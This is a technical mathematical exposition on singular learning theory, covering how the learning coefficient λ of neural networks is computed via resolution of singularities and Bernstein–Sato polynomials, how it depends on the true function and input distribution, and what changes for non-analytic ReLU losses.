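The split into charts creates another task at the end. A hypersurface produced by one blow-up can appear in several charts under different coordinates, and some applications require identifying which pieces belong to the same hypersurface. To match pieces in two charts, the program traces both charts back to their last common ancestor and then forward again.

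Frühbis-Krüger's running example is x⁵ + y² + z². Singular resolves it with 11 charts, 6 of them final. The blow-ups create four hypersurfaces, with ratios 3/2, 5/4, 7/5 and 6/5. The original surface has ratio 1, which is the smallest. The paper's sample session prints 6/5 instead, because its loop stops one entry early and leaves out the original surface.

### A shortcut through differential equations

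For complex variables, one method avoids resolution entirely. The complex counterpart of λ is the log canonical threshold, or complex threshold for short. In *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, Jaudon (2026) writes both λ and the complex threshold as minimums of ratios from the same resolution. The complex threshold uses every hypersurface on which the resolved function vanishes, while λ uses only those that contain real points.

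The shortcut relies on the Bernstein–Sato polynomial. As Kollár explains in *Singularities of Pairs* (1997), every polynomial f has a non-zero polynomial b(s) and a differential operator P such that

b(s) f^s = P f^(s+1).

The Bernstein–Sato polynomial is the b(s) of lowest degree. For f = w², differentiating w^(2s+2) twice gives (2s + 2)(2s + 1)w^(2s), so b(s) is (s + 1)(s + 1/2) up to a constant factor. Its roots are −1 and −1/2, and the learning coefficient of w² is indeed 1/2.

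The zeta function from the definition of λ explains the connection. Suppose that K is a polynomial and that the prior φ is smooth and vanishes near the boundary of W. Replacing K^z by P K^(z+1)/b(z) and integrating by parts gives

ζ(z) = (1/b(z)) ∫ K(w)^(z+1) P*φ(w) dw,

where P* is the operator that results from moving the derivatives onto the prior. The integral on the right converges as long as z is greater than −λ − 1, so it is finite at z = −λ. But ζ has a pole there. The pole can only come from the factor 1/b(z), which means that −λ is a root of b.

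Computing b is hard. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that the known algorithms use Gröbner bases in an algebra of differential operators. For N parameters, these calculations involve more than 2N variables, and the worst-case bounds on the degrees are doubly exponential. The two-unit network has only four parameters, but its calculation already involves more than eight variables, and 2^(2^8) has 78 digits. A doubly exponential function is still only in E³, far below the bound for resolution in high dimensions.

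The more serious obstacle is that b can have many roots. The negative of the complex threshold is always the largest root, but Saito (2007) shows in *On real log canonical thresholds* that −λ need not be. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no way to tell which root −λ is, and of no algorithm for λ in arbitrary dimension that avoids resolution.

### Real and complex thresholds

The function x² + y² + z² shows how the two thresholds come apart. Applying the Laplace operator, the sum of the three second derivatives, to its power s + 1 gives

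4(s + 1)(s + 3/2)(x² + y² + z²)^s.

The roots of b are therefore −1 and −3/2. The larger root, −1, gives a complex threshold of 1. The real threshold is 3/2, because λ = d/2 for a bowl in d dimensions and here d = 3.

Jaudon traces the difference to the blow-up at the origin. In the chart x = u₁, y = u₁u₂, z = u₁u₃ the function becomes

u₁²(1 + u₂² + u₃²), with Jacobian u₁².

The coordinate u₁ has the ratio 3/2. The bracket is never zero for real u₂ and u₃, but it is zero at complex points such as u₂ = i, u₃ = 0, where i is the square root of −1. Those points give the ratio 1, which is included when taking the minimum over complex points but not over real points.

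This matters for neural networks because squared-error losses behave like sums of squares. At a real point, a sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero. In the two-unit network, this meant two conditions, s₁ = 0 and s₃ = 0. With complex numbers one condition is enough, because s₁² + s₃² also vanishes when s₁ = i s₃. The solution set of a single equation in complex variables is always one dimension smaller than the whole space, and its ratio is at most 1.

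The complex threshold of a loss therefore never exceeds 1, however many parameters the model has. λ is 50 for a regular model with 100 parameters, and 5 for the earlier example of 100 redundant tanh units. In both cases the complex threshold is a valid lower bound for λ, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the size of the model. It does equal λ for monomials such as w₁²w₂⁴.

Working with the ideal behind the loss removes some of the difference between the real and complex thresholds. The ideal generated by x, y and z has threshold 3 over both the real and the complex numbers, and half of that is the correct coefficient, 3/2. But the thresholds can still differ when a generator is itself a sum of squares. Consider three hidden units that square their inputs, with input weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and all output weights fixed at 1. The network's output is (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)x². If the true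 function is zero, the ideal has one generator, w₁² + w₂² + w₃². Half its real threshold is the correct λ = 3/4, but half its complex threshold is 1/2.

### Covering the whole zero set

A resolution near one point gives only the local coefficient there, while the global λ is the minimum of the local coefficients over all of W₀. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that factoring a polynomial in two parameters gives the local coefficient at all but finitely many points of W₀. With more parameters, the exceptional points can form curves and surfaces.

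The number of pieces of W₀ also grows quickly. With H tanh units, one input and a true function of zero, the sheets arise as they did for two units: each unit has a zero input weight, a zero output weight, or cancels against other units whose input weights equal its own up to sign. Each way of dividing the units among these cases gives one flat sheet of dimension H. There are 6 sheets for two units and 16,430,176 for ten. If we count sheets as the same type when they differ only by permuting the units or reversing the signs of both of a unit's weights, the 16 million sheets reduce to 139 types.

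In this example one resolution is still enough, because every sheet passes through the origin. Any neighbourhood of the origin contains points from all the sheets, so no nearby point can have a smaller local coefficient than the origin. If the true function is not zero, at least one hidden unit must be active, and the active units differ from sheet to sheet. No single point then lies on every sheet, so the calculation also includes finding the most degenerate points.

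## Why does the answer depend on the true function and the inputs?

K(w) depends on both the true function and the inputs, so changing either can change the zero set W₀ and λ. In a regular model, λ is d/2 for any true function, but Lau and colleagues note that in a singular model it depends on the data distribution. The two-unit tanh network is small enough to work through as an example.

### Three true functions for one network

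When the true function is zero, λ is 2/3. If the true function is instead tanh(x), with the same network, noise and spread of inputs, one hidden unit can reproduce it with both weights equal to 1, so the other unit is redundant.

The zero set W₀ now consists of curves instead of two-dimensional sheets. Apart from swapping the units or reversing the signs of both of a unit's weights, the network can match tanh(x) in three ways. In the first two, unit 1 computes tanh(x) with a₁ = b₁ = 1, and unit 2 outputs zero because either a₂ or b₂ is zero. In the third, both input weights equal 1 and the output weights add up to 1.

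Where unit 2 is silent and its input weight differs from 1 and −1, the local coefficient is 3/2. At most of these points, three combinations of the weights change the output at first order and one direction leaves it unchanged, so K behaves like a sum of three squares. At a₂ = b₂ = 0, K behaves like u² + v² + a₂²b₂², where u and v are the errors in the two weights of unit 1. Each of the three terms contributes 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

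The shared case is more degenerate. To see why, write b₁ = 1 + β₁ and b₂ = 1 + β₂ and expand around the shared weight:

f(x, w) − tanh x = t₀ tanh x + t₁ x tanh′x + t₂ x² tanh″x / 2 + …,

with t₀ = a₁ + a₂ − 1 and t_k = a₁β₁^k + a₂β₂^k for k ≥ 1. The higher terms add no new conditions, because

t₃ = (β₁ + β₂)t₂ − β₁β₂t₁,

and so on up the series. The functions tanh x, x tanh′x and x² tanh″x are linearly independent on an interval, so their contributions cannot cancel. K is therefore equivalent to t₀² + t₁² + t₂².

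Suppose that a₁ is not zero; otherwise exchange the units. Then t₀ and t₁ can replace a₁ and β₁ as coordinates. Setting t₁ = 0 gives β₁ = −a₂β₂/a₁, and substituting this into t₂ leaves a₂β₂²(a₁ + a₂)/a₁. Since a₁ + a₂ is close to 1, K is equivalent to

t₀² + t₁² + a₂²β₂⁴.

The terms share no variables, so their coefficients add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. This is the smallest value on W₀, so λ = 5/4. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* obtains the same 3/2 and 5/4 from its general bound. That bound agrees with Aoyagi's exact results for tanh networks with one input.

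The extra volume comes from weights whose errors cancel. Suppose both units have output weight 1/2, and their input weights are 1.1 and 0.9. At x = 1 the output is 0.7584, while tanh(1) is 0.7616, an error of about 0.003. If both input weights are 1.1, the error is 0.039, twelve times larger. When the input weights are on opposite sides of the true weight, their first-order errors cancel, so they can be much further from it for the same loss.

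Finally, let the true function be tanh(x) + tanh(2x), which needs both units. W₀ shrinks to eight isolated points, which differ only by exchanging units and reversing signs. Near each point, every small change to the four weights alters the output at first order, so K grows quadratically in every direction and λ = d/2 = 2.

| True function | Zero set W₀ | λ | λ log n for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
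| 0 | two-dimensional sheets | 2/3 | 9.2 |
| tanh(x) | curves | 5/4 | 17.3 |
| tanh(x) + tanh(2x) | eight points | 2 | 27.6 |

BIC charges 27.6 in all three cases.

The true function also determines where on W₀ the minimum lies. In a wider network learning tanh(x), the spare units can either have zero weights or copy the true input weight. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients*, copying gives the smaller value for up to nine spare units, and zero weights do beyond that. For example, with three spare units, copying gives 5/3, below the 11/6 calculated earlier for zero weights.

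The learning coefficient λ also depends on the true distribution in mixture models. Lin analyses a two-component mixture with nine parameters for a table of two three-valued variables. Its λ is 5/2 if one component can reproduce the true distribution and 7/2 if both are needed. The formula for mixtures of normal distributions in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) also depends on the true number of components.

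These values change in jumps. If the true function is tanh(x) + c tanh(2x), then λ is 2 for every non-zero c, even 10⁻¹⁰, and drops to 5/4 at c = 0. The volume itself changes smoothly with c, and when c is small but non-zero, the exponent 2 becomes visible only at tolerances far below c². Drton and Plummer conclude that a statistician cannot estimate the truth from data and then look up its coefficient, because the estimate will almost never exactly match one of the special cases where λ is small.

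### Changing only the inputs

Return to the zero truth, and suppose that every input equals the same non-zero number x₀. K is then half of f(x₀, w)², and a perfect fit requires only one equation:

a₁ tanh(b₁x₀) + a₂ tanh(b₂x₀) = 0.

The solutions form a three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional parameter space. Near a smooth point of this surface, K behaves like the squared distance from the surface, so the local coefficient is 1/2. The only singular point is the origin, where blowing up all four weights adds the ratio (3 + 1)/4 = 1. This is larger than 1/2, so λ = 1/2. Data of this kind cannot distinguish a network that outputs zero everywhere from one that merely outputs zero at x₀.

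Adding one nonzero input whose absolute value differs from that of x₀ is enough to restore the coefficient to 2/3. Near the origin, the output is a combination of s₁ and s₃ with factors close to x and −x³/3, so the outputs at two such inputs give two independent linear equations for s₁ and s₃. The two outputs therefore generate the same ideal as s₁ and s₃, and no other point of W₀ has a smaller coefficient. Adding −x₀ would not help, because tanh is odd and the output there is −f(x₀, w).

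The input distribution thus determines which parameter changes affect K. For any density that is positive on an interval, K depends on both s₁ and s₃ and lies between two positive constant multiples of s₁² + s₃². Changing to another such density changes only these constants, which do not affect λ by Lin's theorem, so λ = 2/3 for this network and truth in every such case. For networks with several inputs and a non-polynomial analytic activation function, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients* proves that its bounds hold when the input density is positive around the origin and the true units have distinct non-zero input weights. Discrete inputs need separate treatment.

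The constants still matter in practice. If the inputs are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of −1 and 1, the coefficient of s₃² in K falls from 1/126 to a millionth of that. The exponent is still 2/3, but observing it requires a far smaller tolerance or far more data.

The number of input values needed to give the same λ as an interval depends on the true function. If both units are active, the true parameter is an isolated point with λ = 2 when the inputs cover an interval. With only three input values, K is a sum of three squares, so its Hessian has rank at most three and λ must be less than 2. Wider networks also need more input values. With 100 hidden units and a true function of zero, λ is 5 for inputs on an interval. If we fix the input weights, each input value imposes one linear condition on the output weights, so k input values give λ ≤ k/2. Nine input values therefore give λ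 ≤ 9/2, which is less than 5.

When inputs have many dimensions, the data can leave whole groups of weights undetermined. If a pixel is zero in every image, the weights attached to it never affect the output and add nothing to λ. If two pixels always have the same value, they affect each unit in the next layer only through the sum of their weights to that unit.

### What is missing for a trained network

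The distribution of natural images or written text has no formula, so nobody can write down the integral that defines K, let alone the equations of W₀. Even the two-parameter algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues requires a polynomial equivalent to K as input. Successive words in a text are also not independent, and they describe extending Watanabe's theory beyond independent draws as an open problem.

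In Bayesian theory, statisticians usually deal with the missing formula by assuming that some parameter of the model generated the data, as Hirose describes. This assumption is reasonable in a proof about a small network. For a language model, it would mean that some setting of the weights exactly reproduces the probabilities of human writing, and there is no reason to expect that.

Even a close approximation of the true function would not be enough, because λ can change abruptly when the function changes only slightly. An exact calculation requires knowing which terms are exactly zero, and a measurement can only show that they are small.

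Training also leaves it uncertain where the weights are relative to W₀. Suppose a two-unit network learns tanh(x) and training stops at b₁ = 1.02 and b₂ = 0.97. The nearest point of W₀ may be one where both units contribute to tanh(x), with coefficient 5/4. But if the true function contains a second unit too small to detect in the data, the coefficient is 2. The weights alone do not determine which coefficient is correct. In a large network, the optimizer also lowers the training loss L_n rather than L, and it usually stops before reaching an exact minimum of L_n. In applications, Lau and colleagues therefore have to use a point found from L_n instead of a minimum of L, and they report no adverse effects from this in their experiments.

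Watanabe gives a method for estimating λ from data without knowing the true distribution or the formula for K. The sampling methods for large networks build on this method.

### If no parameter reproduces the truth

The volume law does not require the truth to be realizable, so λ still exists and is rational as long as L is analytic. Its link to the free energy is in doubt only if the truth is both unrealizable and singular for the model.

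Sometimes the link survives even then. Suppose that the true function is x² and that the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. Every function the two-unit network can compute is odd, so the product of x² and f(x, w) averages to zero, and

K(w) = (average of f(x, w)²)/2 + (average of x⁴)/2.

The last term does not depend on w. The network's best approximation to x² is the zero function, and λ is 2/3, the same as when the true function is zero. The relatively finite variance condition also holds, so the free energy has the usual expansion. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 instead, the network can partly approximate x², W₀ is a different set, and this argument does not determine λ.

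In other cases the volume exponent exists but no longer predicts learning. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, shows that the usual laws hold if, near the minimum, the loss rises by at least a fixed multiple of the divergence between the best distribution in the model and the distribution at w.

His example of a model and truth that violate this condition has one parameter, a. The data come from a standard normal distribution in the plane, centred at the origin. The model is a normal distribution with the same variance, centred at

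(a, √(1 − a² + a⁴)).

The squared distance from the origin to this centre is 1 + a⁴, so for small a the centre moves almost along a circle around the true centre. The loss exceeds its minimum by only a⁴/2, which gives λ = 1/4. But the distribution changes at first order in a, so random variation in the data easily moves the estimate along the circle, typically to a distance of order n^(−1/6) from a = 0. The excess loss of a parameter drawn from the posterior is then of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n, or 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶ for a million data points.

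Another kind of failure occurs when different functions fit equally well. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, fit a single sigmoid unit, an S-shaped step from 0 to 1, to a true function shaped like a plateau with a slope on each side. The unit can follow only one slope. Two mirror-image parameters, (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), fit equally well on average but compute different functions.

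On any actual sample, one of the two fits better by luck, and the total advantage in log likelihood is of order √n. The expected free energy becomes

nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1),

where μ measures the size of the random advantage, and λ̂ and m̂ are averages over the tied optima. For a million data points √n is 1,000 and log n is about 14, so the new term can easily outweigh the one with the learning coefficient. Near each optimum the model is regular, with λ = 1, and the ordinary local law holds. An exact tie like this one relies on a symmetry of the data. Near ties need no symmetry, and they have the same effect until n is large enough to separate the candidates.

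For a real network nobody knows which of these cases applies, because checking the condition requires the same unknown distribution as computing λ.

### Averaging over candidate truths

Statisticians face a simpler form of this problem when choosing between models. To decide how many hidden units the data support, they would like to penalize each network by its learning coefficient, but that coefficient depends on the true number of hidden units. Drton and Plummer call this a paradox of circular reasoning, and their criterion, sBIC, resolves it.

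The method starts from a list of candidate models, some contained in others. For a model i and each model j inside it (including i itself), let λ_ij be the coefficient of model i when the truth is a typical member of model j, and let m_ij be its multiplicity. If the truth were in model j, the marginal likelihood of model i would be approximately

Z_ij = P_i (log n)^(m_ij − 1) / n^(λ_ij),

where P_i is the likelihood of the best fit in model i. Since the truth is unknown, sBIC averages these values, and it weights each candidate truth by how well the data support model j:

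Z_i = (sum of Z_ij Z_j) / (sum of Z_j), with both sums over all j inside i.

The unknown Z_i appears on both sides, but the equations can be solved in order, starting with the smallest model. Each step is a quadratic equation with exactly one positive solution, and log Z_i is the sBIC score. Drton and Plummer include the smaller models because averaging only over the posterior within model i would put almost all of the weight on truths that need the whole model, and the result would be BIC again.

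A tanh network with one hidden unit has λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2 if the true function is zero, and λ = 1 if the true function is a one-unit network. With two hidden units, λ is 2/3, 5/4 or 2, depending on whether the true function needs zero, one or two units. If n = 1,000 and, for simplicity, the zero-, one- and two-unit models all fit the data equally well, with P_i = 1, then Z₂ ≈ 0.0084 for the two-unit network. If we knew that the true function was zero, the value would be n^(−2/3) = 0.01. BIC gives n^(−2), or one millionth.

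Drton and Plummer assume, among other things, that at least one candidate model contains the truth. They prove that the sBIC score of any such model then differs from its log marginal likelihood only by a bounded amount.

The criterion can also use bounds in place of exact coefficients. One simulation used data on eight yes-or-no items generated by four equally large hidden classes. BIC selected the right number of classes in 3 of 100 samples with 50 observations and in 53 of 100 with 100 observations. A version of sBIC that used simple upper bounds did so in 85 and 96 samples, respectively. But the result depends on the choice of bound, and a version that matches a uniform prior on the class sizes almost always selected six classes, the largest number allowed.

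The table of pairs prevents this method from being used on deep networks. For reduced-rank regression with five responses and three covariates, the table has ten entries, all given by a known formula. For example, a model that allows ranks up to 3 has λ = 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 or 15/2 when the true rank is 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively. There is also a formula for one-input tanh networks, where a table for up to 100 hidden units has 5,151 entries.

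Each layer of a deep network multiplies the number of cases to consider for the true function. With ten hidden layers of up to 100 units each, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible combinations of widths, and about 10³⁷ pairs in which one network fits inside another. The true function can also have special structure unrelated to width, such as a low-rank weight matrix or several units that share weights. A formula could in principle cover all these cases, as it does for reduced-rank regression, but no such formula exists for deep networks with nonlinear activation functions. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients* leaves the extension of its bounds beyond one hidden layer to future work.

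Even with a complete table, computing sBIC would require training every smaller network on the list, because each network's score depends on the best fits of the models it contains. And if the data are text or images, probably none of these networks can represent the true function exactly.

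## What changes when the loss is not analytic?

If the activation function has a kink, as ReLU does, K may not have the convergent power series that the exact calculations for tanh networks relied on. The volume exponent can then be zero, meaning that the volume shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. A rational exponent still exists under fairly broad conditions, but much of the statistical theory built on it has not been proved for non-analytic losses.

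### Where the theory uses power series

Watanabe's argument, set out in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025), uses analyticity twice. The first use is in Hironaka's theorem, which turns K into the square of a monomial, M(u)², in suitable coordinates u.

The other step concerns the data. In the same coordinates, the log likelihood ratio for a single data point must equal M(u) times an analytic function a. Adding up the ratios for n data points then gives

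nM(u)² − √n M(u) ξ_n(u).

The first term is nK, and the second is the random fluctuation, where ξ_n is a random function whose typical size does not grow with n. Both terms are of order 1 where K is about 1/n, which is the region that determines the free energy. The fluctuation therefore changes the bounded term in the free energy but not λ log n. The argument relies on ξ_n being continuous in u, which comes from a.

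A network with one weight shows how the second step can fail when the first succeeds. Let the output be ReLU(wx), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. If the true function is zero, the noise has variance 1 and the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, then K = w²/12 for both signs of w, so K is analytic and λ = 1/2. But the output divided by w is ReLU(x) when w is positive and −ReLU(−x) when w is negative, so *a* is discontinuous at w = 0.

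This case is easy to fix because the model is regular on each side of w = 0. We can apply the theorem to the two half-lines separately and add the marginal likelihoods, and the free energy still contains (1/2) log n. If the model also has a bias c, however, its output at data point x_i is ReLU(wx_i + c), which has a kink along the line wx_i + c = 0. Each new data point adds another line, so no fixed division of the parameter space works for every n.

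### Two ways to lose the exponent

Consider K(w) = exp(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0. This function has derivatives of every order, but they all vanish at w = 0. Its Taylor series there is zero, although K is positive everywhere else. The condition K ≤ ε means that |w| is at most 1/√(log 1/ε), so

V(ε) = 2/√(log 1/ε).

When ε falls from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶, V only falls from 0.47 to 0.33. Every positive power of ε eventually becomes much smaller than V, so the volume law would have to have λ = 0 and a multiplicity of 1/2, which is not an integer. The free energy penalty grows like (1/2) log log n instead of a multiple of log n.

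A single ReLU unit with a bias fails in a different way. Let the output be a·ReLU(bx + c), again with a true function of zero and inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The largest value of bx + c is |b| + c, so if c < −|b|, the unit is off for every input. Small changes to the weights leave it off, so K is zero on an open region of parameter space.

If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1 for each parameter, this region has probability 1/4. V(ε) is therefore always at least a quarter of the total, so its exponent is 0. The marginal likelihood is at least a quarter of the likelihood under the truth, so the penalty never exceeds log 4, or about 1.4. With tanh in place of ReLU, λ is 1/2 and the penalty for a million data points is about 6.9.

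A non-constant analytic loss on a connected domain cannot be constant on an open region. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses the underlying fact that a real analytic function on such a domain is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. If the function were zero on an open region but not everywhere, its power series at the region's edge would have only zero coefficients, so the function would also be zero beyond that edge.

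Averaging over inputs makes K smoother than the unit's output, but K is still not analytic. Suppose that b is positive and c = −b + s. For small positive s, the unit responds only to inputs in an interval of length s/b, and K = a²s³/(12b). For negative s, K is zero. The output has a jump in its first derivative, whereas K has continuous first and second derivatives and a jump in its third.

The result also depends on the input distribution. If the inputs are normally distributed instead, every unit with b ≠ 0 is active for some inputs, so the open region disappears. But for fixed a ≠ 0 and c < 0, K near b = 0 is approximately a constant times |b|⁵ exp(−c²/(2b²)). All its derivatives vanish at b = 0 and V(ε) shrinks like 1/√(log 1/ε), so an ordinary ReLU unit can behave like exp(−1/w²).

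### Which networks have this problem?

Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients with a non-zero denominator. Nikolaou and colleagues use these rules to prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is analytic in its parameters if its components are. The table shows whether common components are analytic.

| Component | Analytic? | Reason |
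|---|---|---|
| Tanh, GELU, SiLU | yes | smooth formulas with convergent power series |
| Softmax | yes | exponentials divided by a positive sum |
| Normalization with a positive constant | yes | the constant keeps the square root away from zero |
| ReLU | no | kink at zero |
| Max pooling | no | kink where the two largest inputs are equal |
| Top-k expert routing | no | output can jump when the ranking changes |

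GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. Both look like a rounded ReLU. A transformer with GELU, softmax attention and the usual normalization is analytic. Adding top-k routing, which sends each token to the k sub-networks, or experts, with the highest scores, makes it non-analytic whatever activation function the experts use.

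Rounding is also non-analytic. If a computer stores weights to a fixed precision, all the real numbers that round to the same stored value give the same loss. The volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum then stops shrinking once ε is small enough, so every exact exponent describes an idealized network with real-valued weights.

K need not be analytic even if the network is. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that K is analytic if the loss on each data point is analytic in the data and parameters together and the data lie in a closed, bounded set. If the data are unbounded, very large inputs can make K non-analytic. For example, if the network outputs tanh(wx), the true function is zero, and the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, then K is proportional to |w| near zero. This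 gives λ = 1, twice the regular value for one parameter. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length doesn't have this problem, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. K is then a finite sum, which is analytic if the network is.

### What is proved for ReLU networks

The most general result is an upper bound on the free energy. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, assume that a ReLU network generated the data, with Gaussian noise. The fitted network must be at least as deep and, in each corresponding hidden layer, at least as wide. Any extra layers must be at least as wide as the last hidden layer of the true network. They prove that

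E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the noise and C is a constant. If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, λ_ReLU is half the number of weights and biases in the network that generated the data.

For example, suppose the true network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output. It has 61 parameters, so λ_ReLU = 30.5. This bound still applies if the fitted network has three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, although half of that network's parameter count is about one million.

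The proof does not require a resolution. By Jensen's inequality, the expected free energy of any model exceeds nS by at most −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. Restricting the integral to a smaller region can only increase this bound, so the proof only needs one sufficiently large region in which K is at most of order 1/n.

Nagayasu and Watanabe build this region from inactive units. Beyond the first hidden layer, a unit receives only non-negative inputs, so negative incoming weights and a negative bias keep it off. Small changes to these parameters have no effect, and neither do changes to its outgoing weights. For extra layers, they instead make all the relevant weights and biases positive, so that the units carrying the signal stay on and each layer acts as a linear map, which the output layer can undo. Only the parameters that correspond to the true network need to be accurate to within about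 1/√n, and each of them contributes 1/2 to the bound.

If the inputs are unbounded in both directions, a first-layer unit with a non-zero input weight responds to some of them. Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore also require the outgoing weights of spare first-layer units to be small, which adds a term that grows with the width of that layer. For normally distributed inputs, this term overstates the penalty. A spare unit with a fixed negative bias and input weights of order 1/√(log n) is active so rarely that its outgoing weights can vary freely. Such a unit adds only a multiple of log log n to the penalty.

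The bound is not tight even for bounded inputs. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden unit of the true network therefore has one direction in parameter space that needs no precision. In the example with 61 parameters and five hidden units, this reduces the bound from 30.5 to 28.

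Nagayasu and Watanabe do not prove a matching lower bound. To bound the generalization error by λ_ReLU/n, they have to assume that the error has an asymptotic expansion. The true function must also be a ReLU network, or close enough to one that the best parameter has a divergence K much smaller than 1/n. For a million data points, that means far below 10⁻⁶.

Aoyagi aims for exact learning coefficients in networks with one hidden layer. For fixed weights, a ReLU network is linear within each of the regions into which it divides the input space. Her method removes units that stay off for every input, sorts the remaining units into groups, and adds up the known coefficients of a linear network for each group. For a single unit that learns ReLU(x), the formula gives λ = 1. A direct calculation gives the same value, because one combination of the unit's three parameters sets the slope, another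 sets the position of the kink, and the third has no effect.

The boundaries between regions move with the weights, however, and this can add a term that the linear formula leaves out. Suppose that two units share the task of computing ReLU(x) equally, and that errors in their biases give the output

½ReLU(x + q) + ½ReLU(x − q).

This is exact except between −q and q, where the error is a triangle of height q/2. With inputs uniform between −1 and 1, K = q³/24 for small positive q. The combined slope and offset of the two units add two squared terms, P² and Q², so near this parameter K is equivalent to P² + Q² + |q|³. The local learning coefficient is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3. Aoyagi's formula instead gives 1 if the two units form one group and 2 if they form separate groups, so the theorem appears to need an extra condition that excludes such cases.

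Aoyagi also treats a softmax applied to the outputs, with squared error as the loss. Because softmax depends only on differences between outputs, λ is the same as for a network that subtracts the first output from each of the others and outputs only those differences. This step does not depend on the activation function.

### An experiment with ReLU and GELU

Muta and Imaizumi prove that, for an analytic loss, the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ, where λ is the local coefficient. If the rank is r, they find coordinates in which K is a sum of r squares plus a non-negative function of the other coordinates. Wherever K ≤ ε, the r squared coordinates lie within √ε of zero, so the volume of this region shrinks at least as fast as ε^(r/2).

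They then tested the inequality on GELU and ReLU networks with three inputs, one output and a true function of zero. The networks had either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. For each network, they chose five parameter settings that compute the zero function. In the first, every unit in the last hidden layer had a zero output weight. In the others, between one and four of these units had zero input weights instead. No exact coefficients were available, so they estimated λ by sampling and compared it with the eigenvalues of the Hessian, using 1,024 normally distributed inputs.

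For GELU, twice the estimated coefficient was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. For ReLU, Muta and Imaizumi report that the results do not clearly support this bound.

This is weak evidence that the inequality fails for ReLU. The sampled coefficients could be wrong, and the Hessian is not well defined at four of the five parameters. A unit with zero input weights is at its kink for every input, so software has to choose a slope there by convention. Muta and Imaizumi's lemma also requires only three continuous derivatives for the basic coordinate change, so the volume bound should hold for any ReLU loss that is this smooth near the minimum, even if it is not analytic.

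### Do piecewise losses still have a rational exponent?

ReLU, max pooling and top-k routing all divide the parameter space into pieces, and for a fixed input the network is analytic on each piece. This is a much milder departure from analyticity than exp(−1/w²). *Dead Directions* (2026) gives a small example in which the kink in ReLU does not change how fast K grows. When both weights of a hidden unit in a two-layer network start at zero and grow in proportion to t, K grows like t⁴ whether the unit is linear or ReLU. Growth along one path does not determine a volume, but there is a general theorem about volumes.

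The theorem concerns globally subanalytic sets, which are roughly the sets that can be built from finitely many inequalities between analytic functions on bounded regions, using unions, complements and projections. A function is globally subanalytic if its graph is. Comte, Lion and Rolin proved that if a globally subanalytic set varies with a parameter, its volume is a polynomial in globally subanalytic functions of that parameter and their logarithms, wherever the volume is finite. *Lebesgue measure theory and integration theory on non-archimedean real closed fields* (2014) gives the full statement.

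Suppose that K is globally subanalytic and W is bounded, and let the tolerance ε be the varying parameter. Near zero, a non-zero globally subanalytic function of one variable behaves like a constant times ε^r with r rational. The rational powers come from a result called the preparation theorem, which *On subanalytic geometry* (2025) uses to describe such integrals. The leading term of the volume is therefore

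V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^k,

where λ is a non-negative rational number and k is a non-negative integer. This is the usual volume law with k = m − 1, except that λ can now be zero. K does not have to be smooth or even continuous.

The exponents can still differ from those of analytic losses. Suppose a network has one parameter s and output ReLU(x − 1 + s) + ReLU(−s), again with uniform inputs and a true function of zero. K is s³/12 for small positive s and s²/2 for negative s. Most of the volume where K is close to zero lies on the positive side, so λ = 1/3. An analytic K with one parameter must have an even power as its leading term at an isolated minimum, so λ can only be 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

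K is also an average over inputs, and as *Mellin transforms of power-constructible functions* (2023) points out, integrating a globally subanalytic function over some of its variables can produce a function that is no longer globally subanalytic. Allowing sums of products with logarithms gives a class that is closed under integration, according to *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions* (2009). But the volume theorem does not directly apply to a K that contains logarithms. For example, if K = w² log(1/|w|), the volume is approximately 2√(2ε/log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is still 1/2, but the logarithm has the power −1/2, which the usual law does not allow.

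Language models avoid this difficulty because their K is a finite sum and needs no integration. If the weights are bounded and every normalization includes a positive constant, the exponentials in the network have bounded arguments. K is then globally subanalytic, even with ReLU and top-k routing, and the exponent is rational.

In the other case, the inputs to a ReLU network are uniform on a box and the true function is another ReLU network. The regions of input space are polytopes whose corners are ratios of polynomials in the weights. Integrating the squared error over such a region gives another ratio of polynomials, such as a²s³/(12b) for the single unit. K is therefore globally subanalytic. With normally distributed inputs, K can fail to be globally subanalytic because of the factor exp(−c²/(2b²)).

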